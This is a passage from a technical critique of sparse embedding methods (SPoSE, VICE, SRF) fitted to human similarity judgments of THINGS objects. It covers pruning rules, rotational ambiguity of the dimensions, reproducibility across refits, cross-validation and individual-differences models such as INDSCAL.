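### Which columns survive

After the fit, the researcher has to decide which of the nearly empty columns to discard. The rules differ between methods, and even between two SPoSE fits:

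| Fit to THINGS | Columns at the start | Rule | Columns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, 2019 | 90 | discard if the average weight is below 0.02 | 49 |
| SPoSE, 2023 | 90 | discard if every weight is below 0.1 | 66 |
| VICE, 2022 | 100 | discard if five or fewer objects have a weight that is above zero with at least 95% probability | 44 on average |
| SRF, 2026 | set in advance | none; use the number of columns that best predicts held-out similarities | 35 |

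An average weight of 0.02 over 1,854 objects is a total of about 37. If 15 objects have a weight of 2 on a column and all others have zero, the total is 30, so the 2019 rule would delete the column and the 2023 rule would keep it. The reverse is true of a column with a weight of 0.05 on every object. The counts of 49 and 66 therefore don't measure quite the same thing. But most of the increase probably came from the additional judgments, because Hebart and colleagues had predicted about 66.5 dimensions by extrapolating from fits to parts of the smaller data set.

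VICE's rule has a firmer statistical basis, but its strictness depends on the size of the collection. The six objects it requires are 0.3% of THINGS but a sixth of the 36 foods that Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted, so a property of only four or five foods can't count as a dimension. If they applied the 2019 threshold to SPoSE there, a single food with a weight of 0.72 was enough to keep a dimension. On the foods, VICE kept 5 dimensions on average and SPoSE 16, and they predicted choices about equally well (69.3% and 69.8%). Some of the difference in the number of dimensions must come from the rules.

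SRF uses cross-validation instead of pruning, but the entries of a similarity matrix depend on one another, so the training entries can largely determine the held-out ones. Mahner and colleagues show that this favours too many columns, and they prevent it by restricting the entries available for each fit. Their 35 columns predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, against 64.12% for SPoSE's 66. The two models differ by 31 dimensions but only by about one correct prediction in 700 choices, so predictive accuracy gives little help in deciding how many dimensions there are.

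### Whether enough data overwhelm the prior

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the data eventually outweigh the prior in VICE, a point Bayesian statisticians often make in response to worries about priors. The term that contains the prior in the VICE objective is divided by the number of judgments $n$, so it goes to zero as $n$ grows. They use this to explain why VICE and SPoSE predicted almost equally well on the full data set, with accuracies of 63.8% and 63.7%.

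As an account of the predictions, this is right. It doesn't carry over to the axes. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be two rotations of the same table. Every set of judgments $D$ has the same probability under both, so this probability cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{p(W_1 \mid D)}{p(W_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid W_1)\,p(W_1)}{p(D \mid W_2)\,p(W_2)} = \frac{p(W_1)}{p(W_2)} .$$

With an exponential prior and λ = 5, turning A, B and C from their original position to either extreme raises the posterior density by a factor of about 3.3, however many judgments are collected. Making the prior weaker doesn't change which table is favoured, because however small λ is, the table with the smallest sum has the highest posterior density among tables that fit equally well.

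Factor analysts have proved a version of this. They explain the correlations between many measured variables by a few hidden factors, and their table of *loadings* (the counterpart of weights) has the same freedom to rotate. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) showed that, under mild conditions, as the strength of the penalty goes to zero on a fixed data set, the penalized solution tends to the rotation with the smallest penalty among those that fit best. Their loadings may be negative and their axes need not be at right angles, so the theorem doesn't cover SPoSE directly, but the mechanism is the same.

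Choosing λ by cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because held-out judgments show how much shrinkage gives the best predictions but not which rotation is better. The axes therefore depend on a setting that researchers tuned for prediction.

In many cases, two tables fit the data almost, but not exactly, equally well, and more data help to choose between them. Merging two similar columns reduces the penalty by the same amount however many judgments there are, while the loss of fit grows with every judgment, so with enough judgments the columns should split.

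How soon they split depends on the balance between the log-likelihood and the penalty, which is hard to judge from the published values of λ. Zheng and colleagues and Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same objective and fitted about the same 1.5 million judgments, but their best values for SPoSE were 0.008 and 5.75, respectively. If the penalty is read literally as a prior, 0.008 implies an average weight of 125, whereas the largest weight in the densest column was 2.3. At least one of the programs must scale the terms differently from the printed formula. If a program averages the log-likelihood over judgments and keeps λ fixed, more data don't weaken the penalty relative to the likelihood.

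### What VICE's uncertainty leaves out

VICE, a Bayesian method, gives every weight a standard deviation, but these standard deviations don't capture uncertainty about the axes. VICE approximates the posterior by independent normal distributions, one per weight, while rotating a table means changing many weights together. Changing only one weight alters the similarities and worsens the fit, so its standard deviation is small even when the whole table could rotate freely.

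In the example of the three objects, C's weight on the first dimension is 0.64 at one extreme and 0 at the other. A VICE fit near the first extreme might give a weight of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.02 (an invented figure). More judgments would shrink the standard deviation, but the weight in the other solution would still be 0.64 away. The pruning rule has the same problem, because it counts the objects whose weights are reliably above zero in the one solution the fit found.

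When changes to a neural network's parameters leave its predictions unaffected, the posterior has several peaks or continuous ridges, and independent normal distributions can't approximate these well (Kurle, Herbrich and Januschowski, 2022, *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*). *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) reports that single-peaked approximations tend to land between peaks that are close together instead of settling on one, which shifts both the means and the variances.

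Muttenthaler and colleagues chose an approximate posterior with a single peak so that users can treat its means as the embedding. They add that under certain conditions the true posterior becomes normal with unlimited data. Those conditions normally include a single best set of parameters, which may not exist when the table can rotate.

### Sparsity as a hypothesis about objects

The choice of axes is still not arbitrary if the prior is true. Perhaps most properties do apply to few objects. Most things in a house aren't edible and don't have wheels, and a table in which every object had some of every property would be a strange description of them. If so, a researcher who picks the sparsest table is using knowledge about the world that the judgments don't contain. Zheng and colleagues defend their penalty along these lines, citing studies in which people listed the properties of objects.

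Those lists probably exaggerate sparsity. Zheng and colleagues themselves point out that people leave out many properties that most objects share and mention very specific ones. Someone describing a hammer is unlikely to write that it is solid or fits in a room. A property that nearly all objects have in varying degrees can still affect which objects seem similar.

Even if the true table is sparse, minimizing the sum of weights may not find it. Liu and colleagues prove that this criterion identifies the true loadings when each variable loads on at most one factor. Objects in the 2019 embedding are far from meeting that condition, since they typically have non-zero weights on 14 dimensions. For variables with several loadings, Liu and colleagues give an example with seven variables and two factors in which a wrong table has the smallest sum, even though it has fewer zeros than the true one.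 Minimizing the sum of the square roots of the loadings recovers the true table in this example, but that minimization is harder. They found that the two criteria agreed in most of their simulations and real data, and they recommend starting with the plain sum. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) also treats sparsity as helpful only under conditions on where the zeros are.

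Researchers can test the hypothesis, but not with prediction scores, which are the same for every rotation. They could have people rate every object on a property, so that raters can't omit the ones to which it applies weakly, and count the ratings near zero. They could also take one set of similarities, find the axes that minimize each of three penalties (the sum of the weights, the sum of their square roots, and the spike-and-slab penalty), and compare the results. Disagreement would show that "sparse" is too vague an assumption to fix the dimensions, though agreement wouldn't prove that the true table is sparse. A third test is to simulate choices from a table that isn't sparse and fit SPoSE to them. If the fitted table looks about as sparse as the published ones, the sparsity of the published tables is no evidence for the hypothesis.

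## What changes when the model is refitted

The simplest check on an embedding is to refit the model and see whether the same dimensions reappear. A researcher can change only the random starting values, or can also change the judgments or the fitting method.

### New random starts on the same judgments

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE another 11 times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The number of dimensions varied from 47 to 50. Between any two runs, an average of 38.75 dimensions, or roughly four in five, had a counterpart that correlated with them at 0.8 or more across the 1,854 objects.

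This average doesn't show whether the same dimensions return each time. If the same 39 always return, the embedding has a large stable core and a few columns to ignore. But the average for two runs would be the same if every dimension had a 79% chance of returning in any other run, independently of the rest. In that case, only about four of the 49 would appear in all 12 runs. A list of how often each dimension returns would distinguish these cases.

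Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE and SPoSE on three data sets, running each method from 20 random starts. The data sets were THINGS, about 800,000 judgments on 2,372 adjectives, and a small set that covers every possible triplet of 36 foods. The table gives the average number of dimensions, with the standard deviation across starts in brackets, and the share of dimensions they counted as reproducible.

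| Data set | VICE dimensions | Reproducible | SPoSE dimensions | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 44 (1.59) | 87.0% | 52 (1.82) | 81.3% |
| Adjectives | 21 (0.77) | 76.8% | 22 (1.53) | 71.6% |
| Foods | 5 (0.95) | 87.4% | 16 (1.02) | 62.9% |

VICE has the higher share on all three, although the difference for adjectives could easily be due to chance (p = 0.466). The p-values for the other two, 0.008 and 0.030, are probably too small, because the test treats the runs' scores as independent when each score depends on the other 19 runs.

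VICE reproduces a larger share of its dimensions than SPoSE, but it has fewer to begin with, so it doesn't necessarily reproduce more of them. Multiplying the columns of the table gives about 38 reproducible dimensions for VICE and 42 for SPoSE on THINGS, 4 and 10 on the foods, and 16 for both on the adjectives. VICE's advantage is that it reports fewer dimensions that don't reappear when the model is refitted, about 6 against SPoSE's 10 on THINGS and fewer than 1 against 6 on the foods. This helps a researcher who wants to rely on every dimension, but it doesn't show that VICE recovers more of the structure in the judgments. The models' different pruning rules also contribute to these differences.

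Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted SPoSE to THINGS with about the same judgments and the same pruning rule as Zheng and colleagues, but wrote their own program, trained for twice as many passes through the data and chose λ again. They got 52 dimensions on average, whereas none of the 12 earlier runs had more than 50. The variation between random seeds therefore understates how much the number of dimensions can change when another group repeats the analysis. However, the share of dimensions that reappeared when the model was refitted was about the same in both studies.

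VICE's stopping rule may make the embedding look more stable than it is, because the number of dimensions can stay the same while the dimensions themselves are still rotating. Training counts as converged when that number has not changed for 500 passes through the data, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call representational stability.

### What the matching scores miss

All these scores depend on the criterion for treating two columns as the same dimension, and a correlation of 0.8 is a fairly loose one. If two uncorrelated columns with equal variance are rotated by an angle θ, each new column correlates with its old counterpart at cos θ, which stays above 0.8 up to about 37 degrees. At 45 degrees, the new columns would be even mixtures of the old ones. A dimension can therefore go most of the way to an even mixture and still count as reproduced, if non-negativity permits the rotation.

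Adding a constant to a column or changing its scale also leaves correlations unchanged. In the earlier example with objects A, B and C, the first column at one end of the permitted range correlates at 0.98 with the first column at the other end. They would count as the same dimension under any matching score, although C has a substantial weight in one and none in the other. In a large sparse table, the objects with high weights dominate the correlation. A high score therefore mostly means that the runs agree on those objects, which are also the ones people use to name the dimension.

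Merging can go unnoticed too. Muttenthaler and colleagues paired each dimension with the most similar one in every other run, which allows two dimensions to have the same partner. Suppose one run has separate columns for "plant-related" and "green" and another run has merged them. If the two separate columns have equal variance and correlate with each other at 0.28 or more, each correlates with the merged column at 0.8 or more. Both then count as reproduced, even though the other run has no separate column for either.

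The score in the table also doesn't show whether a dimension is present in every run, because Muttenthaler and colleagues averaged each dimension's best correlations over the other 19 runs before applying the threshold. A dimension with a perfect match in 15 runs and a best match of only 0.2 in the remaining four averages 0.83 and passes.

Choosing the best match among many candidates inflates the correlation somewhat, though chance alone can hardly produce a value of 0.8 across 1,854 objects. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues removed this bias in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), where they fitted VICE to the larger THINGS data set from 32 random starts. They used the odd-numbered objects to find each dimension's best match in the other runs, then calculated the correlation on the even-numbered objects. They averaged the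 correlations after applying the Fisher transformation, which stretches values close to 1, and then transformed the mean back. This can hide a poor match, since correlations of 0.99 and 0.30 have a Fisher average of 0.90 but an ordinary average of 0.65.

The study then kept the run with the highest average. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, likewise published the most reliable of 72 SPoSE runs. This is a sensible way to pick one embedding, but a single new fit will probably be less typical than the published one.

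Mahner and colleagues ran SRF 30 times on each of eight data sets. They split the objects at random 100 times, matched the dimensions on one half and correlated them on the other. Average reliability was 0.96 for THINGS judgments and above 0.99 for three small sets of similarity judgments. It was lowest, at 0.82, for one person's brain responses to 9,841 natural scenes.

These figures include a Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a correlation $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$. Psychologists use it when they split a questionnaire into halves, because a full-length questionnaire measures people more reliably than half of one. That reasoning doesn't seem to apply here, because using all the objects would make the correlation between two columns more precise but not higher. Without the correction, 0.96 becomes about 0.92 and 0.82 becomes about 0.69. The average can also be high when a few dimensions are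 unreliable. If 33 of SRF's 35 THINGS dimensions had a reliability of 0.99 and the other two had 0.45, the average would still be 0.96.

Better matching of dimensions across runs cannot reveal a bias that all the runs share. The runs use the same judgments, choice rule, penalty and search procedure, so if these favour the wrong axes, they do so in every run. Zheng and colleagues attribute the similarity of their runs to the combination of non-negativity and the penalty. The penalty also selects among rotations that fit equally well, so the runs may agree partly because it favours the same rotation each time. A penalty that favoured certain axes more strongly could raise the agreement score without any further evidence about people.

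SRF's reliability is more informative here, because SRF's objective doesn't distinguish between permitted rotations. If the THINGS similarities allowed large rotations, we would expect different starts to end in noticeably different tables, and for the most part they don't. We take this as moderate evidence that non-negativity restricts the axes a good deal. It is only moderate because correlations can stay high even when the axes differ somewhat, and because every run starts from weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The searches therefore begin from similarly diffuse tables and may reach similar solutions even if others fit equally well. A more demanding test would rotate a fitted table as far as non-negativity allows, start the search from there and check whether it returns to the original table.

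### Fewer judgments

Refitting from a new random start uses the same sample of judgments, so any accident of sampling affects every fit. To test how the methods perform with less data, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained both methods on 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the THINGS training judgments. They divided the training set into equal parts of each size and fitted every part from 20 random starts. A 5% part holds roughly 65,000 judgments, fewer than the 90,846 weights in a table with 49 dimensions, and includes only about one in nine pairs of objects.

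With 5% of the data, SPoSE predicted choices only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, its accuracy varied widely depending on the starting values and the part of the data used. VICE did much better than guessing at both sizes and varied little. The difference between the methods was statistically significant at both sizes (p < 0.001), but on the full training set they predicted about equally well.

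On this evidence, VICE is the better choice for small experiments. However, the best strength for SPoSE's penalty may depend on the amount of data, and the published settings are for the full data sets. If Muttenthaler and colleagues also used those settings for the smaller subsets, a badly tuned penalty could explain some of SPoSE's failure.

When there are fewer judgments than weights, the prior has to supply much of the solution. Because the prior is the same in every run, runs can agree even if the judgments don't determine the dimensions. The consistency of VICE's predictions with 5% of the data therefore doesn't show that the judgments determine its dimensions. Agreement between runs is weakest as evidence about people when data sets are small, which is when researchers would most like to rely on it.

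These experiments could have tested the dimensions better than random restarts do. The two halves of the training set share no judgments, so a dimension that appears in both cannot be a sampling accident. Muttenthaler and colleagues report how well the fits to each part predict choices and how many dimensions they have, but not whether the dimensions from one part match those from another. Comparing them would use the same matching procedure as before and need no new participants.

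### How many judgments are enough

Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of judgments a study needs. It assumes that one can round every weight to one of $k+1$ values, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, without losing much accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any single table of weights chosen in advance. The probability that the table's error rate on $n$ random judgments differs from its true error rate by $\epsilon$ or more in a given direction is at most $e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$.

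A fitted table is not chosen in advance, so the guarantee has to cover every table that the search might return. With $m$ objects and $d$ dimensions, there are $(k+1)^{md}$ of them. The probability that the guarantee fails for at least one is at most this number times $e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$. Requiring the product to be no larger than $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{m\,d\,\ln(k+1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

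(The printed proposition has the two error rates the wrong way round, but the same argument proves the useful direction.)

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest $k = 4$, a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.001. With these settings, the formula gives a minimum of about 7.3 million judgments for 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions. The five values only go up to 2, but the largest weight in their THINGS embeddings was about 2.6. Extending the list to 3 in steps of 0.5 raises the minimum to about 8.8 million. With 66 dimensions and the original five values, it is about 9.8 million, more than twice the 4.10 million judgments Hebart and colleagues used to fit their embedding.

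The published embeddings' accuracy on judgments held out of the fit is close to the best possible. This is much better evidence of how well they predict than a worst-case formula that has to cover every conceivable table. The formula is also too coarse to compare good models. SRF and SPoSE differ by 0.15 percentage points in accuracy on held-out choices. To guarantee an error rate to that precision with 66 dimensions, the formula would require about 44 billion judgments, or about 40 for every possible triplet.

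The formula limits only errors in predicting choices, not errors in the axes. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that one can use it to find "the sample size required to identify a representation", which is too strong if a representation includes its dimensions. All rotations of a table have the same error rate, so a guarantee about one applies to all of them. A researcher could meet the requirement with ten million judgments and still not know whether "metallic" should be an axis.

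### From 49 dimensions to 68, or 35

Fits to THINGS judgments have given the following numbers of dimensions:

| Fit | Judgments | Random starts | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, 2019 | 1.45 million | 12 | 49 |
| SPoSE, refitted in 2022 | about 1.5 million | 20 | 52 on average |
| VICE, 2022 | about 1.5 million | 20 | 44 on average |
| SPoSE, 2023 | 4.70 million | 72 | 66 |
| VICE, 2025 | 4.7 million | 32 | 68 |
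| SRF, 2026 | 4.7 million | 30 | 35 |

The last three fits all use the collection of judgments that Hebart and colleagues released in 2023, though the parts used for training may differ.

VICE returned eight fewer dimensions than SPoSE on the smaller data set but two more on the larger one. Its small number of dimensions in 2022 was therefore not a fixed property of the method. The settings had also changed, with the 2025 fit starting from 150 columns instead of 100 and stopping after at most 1,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000. If some columns were still shrinking when training stopped, the count would be too high.

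For SPoSE, the increase from 49 to 66 dimensions matched the earlier extrapolation by Hebart and colleagues, who also expected the number to level off near 67.5. The extrapolation correctly predicted how many dimensions SPoSE returns for these objects, but SRF returns 35 from the same judgments. The number therefore depends on the method as well as the judgments, and leveling off near 67 would not show that people use about 67 dimensions.

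The additional judgments and dimensions did not raise overall accuracy, which was 64.6% for the earlier embedding and 64.1% for the later one. However, the later embedding better predicted similarity ratings within categories, such as among animals or among vehicles, in seven of eight data sets, with a mean improvement of 0.041. We would expect fine distinctions to matter for these ratings. The later embedding has both more dimensions and more precisely estimated weights, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A fit to all the judgments with only 49 dimensions would show how much the extra dimensions contribute.

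The content of the dimensions changed less than their number. Apart from the mixed dimensions that split, Hebart and colleagues describe many of the 66 as very similar to earlier ones and some as finer aspects of an earlier dimension, such as a dessert dimension where there had been a food dimension. They describe these changes qualitatively and don't give the number of dimensions that survived, split or disappeared.

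Less is known about how dimensions correspond across methods. The 2025 VICE study borrowed names for its 68 human dimensions from an earlier SPoSE embedding, matching each to the most highly correlated dimension without using any name twice. The larger of the two published SPoSE embeddings has 66 dimensions, so at least two of the VICE dimensions had no counterpart of their own.

The abstract of the SRF paper states that SRF's dimensions match those of models built for a particular task. For THINGS, the paper's evidence is how well the dimensions predict human judgments. SRF's 35 dimensions predicted held-out choices almost as well as SPoSE, and they reproduced human similarity ratings for 48 objects with a correlation of 0.90, the same as the original SPoSE embedding. These results show that the similarities match, but the paper doesn't compare the 35 dimensions one by one with SPoSE's 66.

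Such a comparison could also show why columns fail to match. We could predict each SRF column from all 66 SPoSE columns together, allowing negative coefficients, and compare that fit with the column's best single match. If a column has no good single match but the 66 columns together predict it almost perfectly, both embeddings contain its information, but along different axes. If they predict it badly, SPoSE lacks something that SRF found. Predicting each SPoSE column from the SRF columns would show what SRF's smaller set leaves out. We wouldn't expect a perfect fit in either direction, because the two methods relate dot products to choices differently.

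SRF probably yields 35 dimensions and SPoSE 66 partly because SRF uses less information about each pair. Before SRF is fitted, each pair's record is reduced to a single number, $(c+1)/(m+2)$, where $m$ is how often the pair appeared and $c$ is how often people kept it together. This discards the identity of the third object and the amount of evidence, so a pair seen three times counts as much in the fit as one seen twelve times. SPoSE uses every judgment with its third object. SRF may therefore be unable to distinguish dimensions that SPoSE can, which would make 35 too low. Or SPoSE may keep columns that fit noise, which would make 66 too high. The two models' nearly equal prediction scores are compatible with both explanations.

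### Why cross-validation can miscount

Cross-validation was used to choose SRF's 35 dimensions. Mahner and colleagues expect this method to favour too many dimensions unless they limit the data used in each fit, because those similarities can determine the held-out ones used to test it.

Suppose an embedding has a single dimension, on which object 1 has a weight of 1. If object 1 has a similarity of 0.6 to object 2 and 0.5 to object 3, then those objects must have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and the similarity between them must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Someone who hides this last value and then predicts it correctly learns nothing new, because the other two similarities already determine it.

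With $r$ dimensions, a reference group of $r$ objects plays the part of object 1. Let $S_I$ be the matrix of similarities within the group, and let $s_p$ and $s_q$ be the lists of similarities between the group and two other objects, $p$ and $q$. If $S_I$ is invertible,

$$S_{pq} = s_p^\top S_I^{-1} s_q .$$

The similarities within the reference group, and between the group and all other objects, are therefore enough to calculate the rest. For 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, that requires about 64,000 of the 1.7 million pairs, or less than 4%, plus the self-similarities of the reference group. If the similarities are exact, every model with 35 or more columns can predict the hidden values without error. The error falls to zero at the true number of dimensions and stays there, so cross-validation can't choose between 35 columns and 60.

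The proof establishes only a tie for exact data, not a preference for too many columns in noisy data. The random error in a hidden similarity is mostly independent of the errors in the visible ones, so surplus columns that fit noise in the visible pairs should predict the hidden pairs worse. Some dependence remains because each judgment affects all three pairs in a triplet. When people keep two objects together, that choice raises the estimated similarity of that pair and lowers the other two. If one of these pairs is hidden and another is visible, they share some noise. Hiding whole triplets would avoid this.

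To limit the training data for each fit, Mahner and colleagues find the smallest random sample of pairs that preserves 90% of the main structure of the matrix, as measured by its leading eigenvalues. For THINGS, this is 65% of the pairs. They write that this limit keeps the training data too small to determine the remaining entries.

Their own results make this doubtful. One of their theorems extends the argument to other patterns of visible pairs. For 35 dimensions, about 64,000 suitable pairs can again be enough to determine the rest, at least locally, and the training sets contained about 1.1 million. The restriction may still lower the chosen number of dimensions, because a smaller sample supports fewer of them, but then the figure of 35 depends partly on the decision to preserve 90% of the structure rather than, say, 95%.

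In simulations by Mahner and colleagues with a known number of dimensions, the procedure came closer to the true number than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The scree test uses the point where the eigenvalues level off, while parallel analysis keeps those that exceed the eigenvalues of random data. The simulated matrices were dot products of non-negative tables with added noise, as SRF assumes. Real choices may not follow this model, and a table may then need extra columns to approximate a relation that isn't a dot product.

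Cross-validation can also leave out real dimensions. Suppose 15 objects share a property, which raises the proportion for each of their 105 pairs by 0.3. Leaving out the dimension adds about 9.5 to the squared error summed over all pairs. But including it requires estimating a weight for each of the 1,854 objects from noisy data. With seven appearances per pair, a proportion has a sampling variance of about 0.02, so a freely estimated column would add roughly 36 to the total. Non-negativity might halve this, since many weights would be zero, but the model would still predict better without the dimension unless there were more judgments.

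The number of dimensions that predicts best therefore depends on the model and the available data. It can be higher or lower than the number people use.

### The cost of a wrong number

Mahner and colleagues argue that a moderately wrong number of columns does little harm in SRF. They support this with a formula for the smallest possible error. If the true table has $r^*$ columns and the fitted one has $r$, the expected squared difference between them, relative to the squared size of the true table, is at least

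$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{r}{r^*}\right)^{1/4}\right)^2 .$$

This is an approximation for large collections of objects. It gives about 3% if the true number of dimensions is 35 and we fit 66, and about 2% if the true number is 66 and we fit 35.

The derivation shows that this tells us little about the dimensions. It assumes that both tables reproduce the similarities equally well, that all columns within a table have the same expected sum of squares, and that different columns overlap little. If each column has a sum of squares $c_1$ in the 35-column table and $c_2$ in the 66-column table, the squared similarities add up to about $35c_1^2$ and $66c_2^2$. These totals must be equal, so $c_2$ is about 73% of $c_1$, and the sum of all squared weights is about 37% larger in the 66-column table. If we treat each table as one long vector, its length is the square root of that sum, which is about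 17% greater for the 66-column table. The distance between two vectors is at least the difference between their lengths, so the squared distance between the tables must be at least about 3% of the 35-column table's squared length.

The 3% would be the actual error only if one list were a scaled copy of the other, so that both pointed in exactly the same direction. The formula does not include their directions, so under the same assumptions two non-negative tables could differ by as much as 237%.

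When the number of columns is right, the formula gives a minimum error of zero, but a refit with zero error could still replace "metallic" with "non-metallic". In the earlier example with six objects and three dimensions, two tables have identical similarities even though each dimension of one is the complement of a dimension in the other. After we reorder the columns to match as well as possible, the squared difference between the tables is still 40% of the size of the table.

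The assumption that columns are equally large is also unrealistic. In the 2019 embedding, the densest column had an average weight of 0.64, while the threshold for keeping a column was 0.02. Fitting the wrong number of dimensions may do little damage to the large columns but remove many of the small ones. In the SPoSE embedding, the large columns include "food-related" and "animal-related", and the small ones include "orange" and "fluffy or soft".

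Simulations could measure the actual error. When Mahner and colleagues tested how well SRF recovers known dimensions in simulations, they gave it the correct number of columns. They also used the correct number when they compared statistical power, with 50 objects and five dimensions at a time, and SRF detected even small SPoSE dimensions well. A simulation could instead generate choices from a table with 66 known dimensions, fit SRF with 35, and record whether each original dimension survives, merges with another or disappears.

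## Tests that could single out one set of axes

Refitting the embedding can't show whether people use the fitted axes. Evidence from outside the pooled judgments could show this, but only if rotating the axes would have changed the result. Researchers often support an embedding by showing that it predicts something else, such as word ratings or brain activity, but many of these tests would have given the same result with other axes.

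### Predicting from all dimensions at once

Suppose we want to predict a rating for every object from an embedding $W$. Linear regression looks for a list of coefficients $\beta$, one per dimension, that brings $W\beta$ as close as possible to the ratings. If we rotate the table to $WQ$ and the coefficients to $Q^\top\beta$, then

$$(WQ)(Q^\top\beta) = W\beta .$$

Any prediction that can be made from one table can therefore be made from the other, so ordinary least squares gives the same predictions from both, including for objects held out of the fit. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. Rotation preserves this sum, so ridge regression also gives the same predictions from both tables at any penalty strength.

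For ridge regression, this assumes that nobody rescales the columns after the rotation. Researchers often standardize each column to a variance of 1 before fitting the regression. If two uncorrelated columns have variances of 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 2.5 and makes their correlation 0.6. Standardizing doesn't remove this correlation, so the penalty now shrinks some combinations of the columns more than others. Ordinary least squares is unaffected because its predictions don't depend on the scale of the columns.

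Mahner and colleagues fitted an SRF embedding to the Small World of Words, a collection of about 2.4 million free associations to 8,647 cue words. They then used ridge regression on all the dimensions together to predict people's ratings of words on nine scales. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for valence (how pleasant a word's meaning is). Because they standardized the dimensions within each fold, the predictions are only approximately invariant to rotation. But in the usual form of ridge regression, with 3,000 words in the training set, their strongest penalty of 100 shrinks the coefficient of an uncorrelated standardized column by only about 3%. Rotating the table would therefore probably change the correlations very little.

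The nine correlations are good evidence that the associations contain information about valence and familiarity, but they don't show that any column measures either. We could replace the columns with their principal components, many of which would have negative entries, and predict valence about equally well. For a test that depends on the axes, we could measure how well the best single column predicts each scale, or how many columns it takes to come close to the full correlation, and then repeat this for rotated tables.

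Contier and colleagues used two kinds of regression to relate the 66 dimensions to brain activity. They used ordinary least squares to measure how well the dimensions predicted each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in the scan), so a rotated table would have been just as accurate. The only earlier step that isn't exactly invariant to rotation is the prediction of each photograph's weights from a neural network's activations, because it used a separately tuned ridge penalty for each dimension.

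The maps of individual dimensions were fitted with fractional ridge regression, which sets the penalty by how much it shortens the coefficient vector. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the predictions again stay the same, but each new map is a mixture of the old ones. After a rotation of 37 degrees, for example, the map for "animal-related" would become 0.8 times the old map plus or minus 0.6 times the map for the other rotated dimension, and it would look as orderly as before.

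Most of the maps were similar across the three participants, but some were not, including those for "feminine (stereotypical)" and "hobby-related". Contier and colleagues conclude from these failures that their procedure doesn't produce replicable maps for just any dimension. That is a fair reply to the worry that the method always finds a pattern, but it doesn't single out one set of axes, because if two maps replicate well across participants, mixtures of them usually will too.

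### People who weight the dimensions differently

A test can favour one set of axes if something acts on each dimension separately. Differences between people may do this. Carroll and Chang (1970), in *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*, assumed that everyone shares the same dimensions but gives them different importance. Their model is known as INDSCAL, for Individual Differences Scaling. In the notation used here, the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ for person $p$ is

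$$S^{(p)}_{ij} = \sum_f d_{pf}\,x_{if}\,x_{jf},$$

where $d_{pf}$ is the importance that this person gives to dimension $f$. In matrix form this is $S^{(p)} = W D_p W^\top$, where $D_p$ has the person's weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In the food and fruit example, bread had weights of (1, 0), apple (1, 1) and lemon (0.5, 1), and these two columns could be rotated without changing the similarities. Suppose that Anna gives both dimensions a weight of 1, while Ben gives food 0.5 and fruit 2.

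| Pair | Anna's similarity | Ben's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| bread and apple | 1 | 0.5 |
| bread and lemon | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| apple and lemon | 1.5 | 2.25 |

In the rotated table, lemon has weight only on the second column, where apple's weight is three times bread's. Apple must then be three times as similar to lemon as bread is, however much importance a person gives each column. This is true for Anna, but for Ben apple is nine times as similar. The rotated table can therefore describe Anna's judgments but not Ben's.

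The general argument takes two people. Suppose another table $V$, with personal weights $E_p$, gives the same similarities for everyone. If no column is redundant and everyone gives every dimension some weight, then $V = WM$ for some matrix $M$, as with a single similarity matrix, and $M E_p M^\top = D_p$ for every person. Multiplying this equation for person $p$ by the inverse of the one for person $q$ gives

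$$D_p D_q^{-1} = M\,(E_p E_q^{-1})\,M^{-1} .$$

The left-hand side is a diagonal matrix of the ratios of the two people's weights, one per dimension. The columns of $M$ are its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors must lie along the original axes. Each column of $M$ then has a single nonzero entry, so $M$ can reorder and rescale the dimensions but not mix them. The scale is a convention, because doubling a column and dividing everyone's weight on it by four changes nothing.

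With more than two people, two dimensions can still mix only if the ratio of their weights is the same for everyone. The proof doesn't use non-negativity, so it also covers nested dimensions.

*Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) gives a shorter reason. A rotation would make the matrix of personal weights non-diagonal, which the model doesn't allow. This excludes rotations of a given shared table, but we still need the comparison between two people to exclude tables that are first stretched and then rotated. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) treats INDSCAL as a special case of a general decomposition of three-way tables, and shows that conditions that make the general decomposition unique also make INDSCAL unique.

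Averaging over people removes this information. Heiser (2016), in his comments on Carroll and Chang's paper, recounts that Horan had already proposed the same model in an article submitted in 1964. But Horan averaged the scalar products across people and did not estimate their weights, so he did not solve the rotation problem. The average of Anna's and Ben's similarities equals the similarities of a single person with weights of 0.75 and 1.5, and one person's similarities always allow rotation. SPoSE and VICE pool the choices instead of the similarities, but they also estimate one table for everyone and ignore who made each choice.

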